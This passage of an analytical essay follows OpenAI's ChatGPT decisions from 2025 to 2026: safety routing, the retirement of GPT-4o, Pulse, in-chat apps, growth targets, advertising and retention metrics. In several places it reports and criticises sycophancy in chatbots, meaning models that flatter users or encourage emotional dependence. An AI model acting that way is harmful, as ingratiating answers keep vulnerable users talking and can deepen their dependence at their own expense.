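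Turley replied that safety routing resembled the routing OpenAI already used for hard questions, and that the aim was always to give answers in line with its published rules. That explains the system but doesn't really answer the complaint. A person who selects GPT-4o instead of leaving the choice on "Auto" has asked OpenAI not to choose for them. OpenAI can reasonably override that choice when someone may be in danger. It is harder to see why users should have to ask to find out that it has done so, and Turley gives no reason in his post.

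Still, safety routing is some of the better evidence for his broader claim. A company that cared only about keeping people talking would be unlikely to interrupt its most devoted customers when they are most emotional. The published model answer is less reassuring. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* pointed out that it ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT easier or better than talking to people, which invites a dependent user to keep talking and praise ChatGPT.

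OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the first official estimate of how many users might be emotionally attached to ChatGPT. About 0.15 per cent of weekly users, and 0.03 per cent of messages, showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

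OpenAI called this an initial estimate and warned that small changes in method could change it a lot. When a condition is rare, even a good detector flags many people who don't have it, and this one may also miss people who do. The figure covers attachment to ChatGPT in general and doesn't show how many of these people used GPT-4o. It supports Altman's "very small percentage", though that percentage amounts to 1.2 million people.

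### Free users lose automatic reasoning

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed part of the router for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. According to the release notes, OpenAI stopped automatically sending these users' harder questions to a reasoning model, so they would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they opened a menu and selected "Thinking". Press reports that OpenAI "withdrew" the router are broadly right, but subscribers on more expensive plans kept automatic switching, and the notes do not mention any change to safety routing.

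OpenAI wrote that it had done this "to maximize choice". This explanation is poor because free users could have had both the menu and the automatic option, as other subscribers did. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost-cutting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* instead blamed people's impatience with slow reasoning models, because they expect faster to mean better.

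Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. Reasoning uses more computing power, and free users don't pay for it. As for speed, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 because, it wrote, "users prefer faster responses". The change affected people who had chosen the reasoning model. If even they wanted quicker answers, free users who had never asked for reasoning probably did too.

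Either way, the decision reversed much of the approach Turley had described in August. He had wanted ordinary people to ask anything without having to "think about what mode to opt into", but four months later most users had to choose a mode to get ChatGPT's better answers to hard questions. In March 2026 OpenAI redesigned the picker for paying users around "Instant", "Thinking" and "Pro", and moved automatic switching into a configuration menu. People were again choosing for themselves, though the names were clearer than those in the old list of models.

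### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro users needed time to move their work, especially creative work, and liked the model's warmth. It said it had since built those qualities into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

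That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put it at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of its 800 million or more weekly users, the number would be at least 800,000. Most users were on the free plan and had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August, so the share among those who could choose it must have been several times higher. OpenAI's argument was also odd because its own head of ChatGPT had warned that usage data can miss what committed users feel.

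Turley promised that OpenAI would tell people when and how it would retire GPT-4o, and it did. But it gave them only 15 days' notice, much less than it gave for other models.

| Model leaving ChatGPT | Announced | Removed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-4o, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
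| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

The last two dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Turley had held up the treatment of enterprise customers as the standard for other users. OpenAI kept Turley's promise in its narrow sense, but two weeks was not the "plenty of notice" that Altman had offered, especially for the one model whose users had already reacted badly to losing it.

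Those users told OpenAI that GPT-5.2 was no substitute. They found it cold, partly because new guardrails discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot can help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, and that some users would grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

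There was a good safety case for retiring GPT-4o, but OpenAI didn't make it in its announcement. In October psychiatrists and psychologists had compared GPT-4o's answers with those of the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. The new model gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers where users showed emotional reliance, and 52 per cent fewer where they talked about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI ran the comparison itself. It chose hard cases, so the figures don't describe ordinary chats, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Even so, the gaps are large and consistent with the sycophancy scores.

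If safety was part of the reason for retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI could have told the users most affected. Instead, it told them that too few people still used the model. Safety routing in ChatGPT had already reduced the risk by sending many of their most sensitive messages to another model. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to developers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez found users rebuilding their companions through developer access, where ChatGPT's safety routing probably no longer protected them.

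## Pulse, apps, growth targets and advertising, from September 2025

In August 2025 Fidji Simo took charge of Applications, the OpenAI division that runs its products, including ChatGPT. She had run Instacart, Turley's previous employer, and before that Facebook's main app. Newser's *OpenAI Bigwig Wants ChatGPT to Be Unavoidable* (2025) describes her task as turning OpenAI's breakthroughs into "must-have consumer products". Altman stepped back to focus on research, computing and safety. Turley kept running ChatGPT, and over the following months he addressed growth and revenue much more openly than before.

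### A briefing every morning

On 25 September 2025 OpenAI released Pulse to Pro subscribers on mobile phones. Until then, ChatGPT had mostly responded to users' requests. Pulse chooses topics overnight based on a user's saved memories, past chats and feedback, researches them, and presents the results as cards in the morning. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Pulse to proactively write you morning briefs*, reported five to ten cards a day.

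Pulse users can connect Gmail and Google Calendar, which are off by default, and can request topics for the next day. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, the feature also draws on news and on subjects related to those a user has already explored. For example, someone who had asked about an urban garden and was known to love tomatoes might get research on the best variety for the space.

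OpenAI warned that Pulse could make unhelpful suggestions, such as advice on a project the user had already finished. The feature was meant to spare people from having to ask, but many of the students who tried it early began to find it useful only after they told it what they wanted to see.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) responds to the obvious worry that the company had built a feed with the heading "Meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling". Pulse shows a limited set of cards, ending with the message "That's all for today". Each card disappears after a day unless the user saves it or asks a follow-up question.

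In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo made the case for Pulse by comparing it with the human assistants wealthy people employ. She noted that the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. But her examples were new treatments for her health condition, painting techniques and weekend events for her family. These are good suggestions, but they aren't errands, and a well-made feed could supply them too.

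Turley explained the thinking behind Pulse in March 2026 on the investors' podcast BG2Pod (*ChatGPT*, 2026). He said most people are busy and find it hard to work out what to delegate, so he wanted a product where "you're not prompting the model, the model's prompting you". He thought Pulse was a great first step but limited, because it wasn't connected to people's lives and couldn't act. He imagined an assistant that would notice when a user had landed and call a cab.

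Critics saw Pulse as another feed. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* called it "a new feed to scroll", and a column excerpted in Briefly's *Sam Altman's Plan to Turn ChatGPT Into a Feed* said most people would recognise it as "a recommendation feed". Zeff wrote that it was meant to get people to check ChatGPT first thing in the morning, as they would social media or a news app.

Pulse's feed has an end, so it is unlikely to keep someone in the app all evening, which supports OpenAI's promise about time spent. But it is very good at bringing people back every day. A user who reads eight cards over breakfast and closes the app has spent four minutes in ChatGPT and counts as a daily user.

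Pulse never became the mass habit its critics feared. OpenAI planned to extend it to Plus subscribers and then to everyone, but Pulse was still available only to Pro subscribers when the company announced it would retire the feature within 14 days. OpenAI directed people to scheduled tasks instead, which let them ask ChatGPT for a daily briefing. It said it had learned that proactive features work best when they are personalised, lead to action and are easy to steer. The replacement is easier to reconcile with Turley's claim, because the user has now requested the daily visit.

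### An operating system with other people's apps

At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI announced that other companies could put apps inside ChatGPT. Zeff (2025) interviewed Turley there for *OpenAI’s Nick Turley on transforming ChatGPT into an operating system*. Turley said ChatGPT was in its "command line era", powerful but lacking affordances, the visible cues that show people what a thing can do. Early computer users had to remember commands, whereas later ones could open an application. Turley wanted ChatGPT to change in the same way, and OpenAI needed partners because it wasn't going to build a music service or replicate Expedia.

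OpenAI had tried this before, with plugins and then the GPT Store, but neither was very successful. The new apps appear during a conversation instead of in a separate store. That makes them easier to find, but ChatGPT then has to select which company to suggest. Zeff asked what would happen if a user wanted snacks and both DoorDash and Instacart had apps. Turley said ChatGPT would show both, starting with the one the user had used before, and would ask for a preference if they had used both. He said it might later favour an app that was much better.

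Zeff then asked whether companies could pay for a better position. "We have no point of view as of today," Turley answered. He said he wouldn't like it if payment led to irrelevant apps, but that it might help identify developers serious enough to invest in exposure.

In August he had told Heath that ChatGPT was magical because there was "no other stakeholder in the middle" and it didn't try to boost a "pay-to-play provider". Two months later he left the question of paid placement open and listed a possible benefit of it. That isn't the same as selling placement, and it was sensible to talk to developers first.

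Turley also told Zeff that ChatGPT was more than a way to fund OpenAI's mission. He called it the "delivery vehicle" for that mission, because the company wants artificial general intelligence to benefit everyone and people benefit through a product they use. He gave the example of a man who had taught himself to code at 89. The argument is attractive, but it makes growth hard to question from inside the company, because a target for user numbers then looks like a moral goal as well as a commercial one.

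### Code Orange and code red

That same month Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of it from four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

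This evidence is the hardest to reconcile with Turley's public statements. In August he had warned against short-term decisions driven by metrics, but in October he endorsed a target for daily use with a deadline less than three months away. The flattering HH version had done very well on that same measure.

The reporters don't say how the memo proposed to reach the goal. OpenAI could gain daily users by attracting new people, by making ChatGPT faster, or by making it more ingratiating, and only the last would plainly break Turley's promise. Someone can also say that a safer model isn't connecting with people without wanting a less safe one, since a careful model can be cold without the coldness making it any safer. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether people return because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

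But the timing matters, because in mid-October Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again, with erotic conversations for adults to follow. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the company as looking for the setting that would attract more users without sending them spiralling. If the head of ChatGPT reports that the safer setting is bad for growth, the staff who adjust it will feel pressure to make ChatGPT flatter people, whether or not anybody tells them to.

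In December Altman declared a "code red" of his own to get staff to improve ChatGPT. Google had released a strong model, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had publicly switched to its Gemini chatbot. OpenAI put off work on advertising, shopping and health agents. The Information wrote that the success of the effort could depend on Turley.

Turley defended the practice to BG2Pod in March. "Code Reds are a tool we use to create focus," he said, explaining that a research lab has many projects going at once and a Code Red lets people drop theirs. This one focused on reliability, speed, personalisation and how it feels to talk to the model, and ended with the release of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. He expected OpenAI to use the tool again, though not all the time.

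That's a fair description of good product work. Delaying ads to fix the basics is what we'd hope for from a company that puts users first, but a company afraid of losing users would do the same. Turley more or less accepted this, saying that competition was good for OpenAI because it forced the company to focus on its customers. His account leaves out the October message and the fact that ChatGPT's user numbers had been an explicit target.

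### From "not an ads-y product" to ads

Turley never promised that ChatGPT would stay ad-free. When Heath pressed him in August 2025, he said he was "humble enough not to rule it out categorically". He said there might be markets where people wouldn't pay but where OpenAI still wanted to offer its best model. He added that he would have to be very careful, and that perhaps "ChatGPT just isn't an ads-y product" because it was so accountable to the user's goals.

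Turley preferred to talk about subscriptions. He had expected them to stall, but the newest users were paying at least as readily as earlier ones. He was also exploring a third source of revenue, a commission when someone buys a product ChatGPT has recommended. He agreed that this income must never influence the recommendation. His biggest worry was that "users might not get that", even if the system worked that way.

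In early December, paying users posted screenshots of ChatGPT suggesting companies such as Target in messages that looked very much like advertisements. Turley replied on X that OpenAI had no live tests of ads and that the screenshots were either not real or not ads. Chen, OpenAI's research chief, was more contrite, saying that anything that feels like an ad needs careful handling, that OpenAI had fallen short, and that it had turned off this kind of suggestion.

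Turley's denial seems to have been accurate, because the suggestions promoted apps and nobody has shown that the companies paid for them, but it was narrow. He told BG2Pod in March that OpenAI had begun discussing internally, "starting end of last year", what principles should govern ads in ChatGPT. In December he had said the company might pursue ads, and within about six weeks it announced that it would.

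OpenAI set out its advertising plans in January 2026 and began testing ads in February with adults in the United States on the free and Go tiers. It promised to keep ads separate from answers, not to sell conversations to advertisers and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. More expensive tiers still had no ads.

Turley defended ads as a way to widen access. He told BG2Pod that subscriptions work badly in countries where people have no credit card or don't use one for software, and that ads could bring OpenAI's best technology to people "regardless of their ability to pay". He said he was proud that the company had published its principles before it had "really gotten started".

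The argument is partly convincing. ChatGPT costs a lot to run, most of its users pay nothing, and in December OpenAI had removed automatic reasoning from the free plan. If ads paid to restore it, many people would be better off. But the tests began in the United States, where credit cards are common and advertisers spend heavily, so people who can't get a card were evidently not OpenAI's first consideration.

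His evidence that the tests were going well was weaker. He said the most common question about ads in OpenAI's support messages was how to run one, not how to turn them off. This shows that businesses want to reach ChatGPT's users, but it is little evidence of how those users feel, since someone who dislikes an ad is more likely to ignore it or leave than to write to customer support.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned as the tests began and explained why in a New York Times essay. She feared that a business built on ads would give the company a growing reason to override its own rules, though she didn't think advertising was wrong in itself and expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs because they thought they were talking to something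 with no hidden agenda.

Her objection is hard to answer because it concerns incentives, which Turley himself had told people to look at. In August he could say of subscriptions that there was "no other angle there", but advertising has since added one. A free user who sends 30 messages gives OpenAI more chances to show an ad than one who sends three, so for the first time OpenAI can earn more when people stay longer.

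The old argument still holds for subscribers who see no ads and pay a flat price, but that may change too. Turley told BG2Pod that an unlimited plan might make no more sense than an unlimited electricity plan, because heavy users want ever more computing power. Charging by use would be fair to light users, but it would also give OpenAI a reason to want even paying customers to use ChatGPT more.

OpenAI's business model used to make it indifferent to how much time everyone else spent in ChatGPT. That indifference now depends on the company keeping a promise. OpenAI may well keep it, and ads that drive people away are bad for business. But Turley claimed in August that users didn't need to rely on the company's good intentions, and that is no longer true for people who see ads.

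### All the points on retention

In March, BG2Pod's interviewer asked Turley to divide 100 points among the numbers he watches, such as users, subscribers and engagement. He said he would put them all on long-term retention. He argued that if enough people are still coming back after three months, ChatGPT must be solving their problems, and revenue follows. As an example, he said OpenAI kept GPT-4 behind a paywall because it couldn't serve it to everyone. GPT-4o was so much easier to run that the company made it free, which increased both revenue and retention.

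The answer is less absolute than it sounds, because just before it Turley had said that OpenAI looks in particular at weekly active users and that "there isn't this one single thing that you can optimize for". He said the true measure of success was whether ChatGPT helped people do what they came for, which differs from person to person. Later he joked that the best metric would be extra hours of sleep.

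Retention really is a better guide than time spent, but it can't do everything he asks of it. Imagine four users over four weeks.

| Imagined user | Time spent | Days used | Still using it after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for a recipe every Sunday | 40 minutes | 4 | Yes |
| Ben gets help with a dissertation, then hands it in | 40 hours | 20 | No |
| Carla asks one quick question each morning | 56 minutes | 28 | Yes |
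| Dan is lonely and talks to ChatGPT for two hours every night | 56 hours | 28 | Yes |

Ben and Dan look similar when measured by time spent, though Ben is finishing a piece of work and Dan may be avoiding people. Carla and Dan look the same when measured by daily use. When measured by retention, Ana, Carla and Dan count as equal successes and Ben counts as a failure, even though ChatGPT may have helped him the most.

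If OpenAI released a better model that got Ben to the end of the dissertation in half the time, the first two figures would fall. If it released a more ingratiating one that turned Ana's Sunday recipe into a two-hour conversation every night, they would rise sharply. Retention wouldn't change in either case, so a team that watched only retention would miss both the improvement and the harm.

Some of what Turley described does point to usefulness. According to outside data that the interviewer had charted, ChatGPT's retention curves "smile", meaning that people who stopped using it often return months later. Turley said people need months to discover which parts of their lives they can hand over to it. Their long breaks also suggest that these users aren't dependent on it.

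He also said that ChatGPT use once fell at weekends and in summer, when people were off work. Search and personalisation changed that, and people now mostly use it on their phones for personal matters. He increasingly saw it as a "thought partner" that could help with a relationship problem or reassure a new parent. These can be the most valuable conversations people have with ChatGPT, but they are also the ones in which it is hardest to tell help from dependence.

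To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to ask people whether they got what they wanted and whether they use ChatGPT more than they would like. It can already do some of this. The 2025 study with MIT measured dependence and compulsive use, and Turley told BG2Pod that OpenAI already uses automatic classifiers to see what people use ChatGPT for. He also regularly contacts users more or less at random to find out what they are doing. But OpenAI hasn't published a regular measure of whether users reach their goals, which Turley says matters most, so outsiders can't check whether they do.

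The help that would most clearly save people time was also late. OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent as an example of such help in August 2025, but Turley admitted in March that it had been "just slightly too early". The models weren't good enough for people to trust it, so they didn't try it on things that mattered. He thought general-purpose agents were close, but said he could predict only the next three months or "eventually".

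### The move to enterprise products

Simo announced in April 2026 that she was taking medical leave after a relapse of a neuroimmune condition. In May a reorganisation under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, moved Turley from ChatGPT to enterprise products, which OpenAI sells to companies. On 9 July Simo told staff that her leave had been longer and harder than expected and that she would become a part-time adviser. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that Brockman would oversee the ChatGPT product business.

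The change took Turley away from ChatGPT as a consumer product. *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, says that ChatGPT's growth slowed in late 2025 and that it missed internal revenue targets. OpenAI then put more effort into coding tools, where it trailed Anthropic. The slowdown helps explain why Turley asked for more daily users in the October memo.

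The move was not necessarily a demotion. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) describes business customers as critical to the company as it heads towards a stock market listing, and Turley had called enterprise a "massive opportunity" two months before he moved. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) said its products reached more than a billion people a week and more than two million businesses, double the number of businesses a year earlier. Other people decide how ChatGPT treats the users who see ads, while Turley now works on the part of OpenAI whose customers are usually employers, who have little reason to pay for a chatbot that keeps staff talking.
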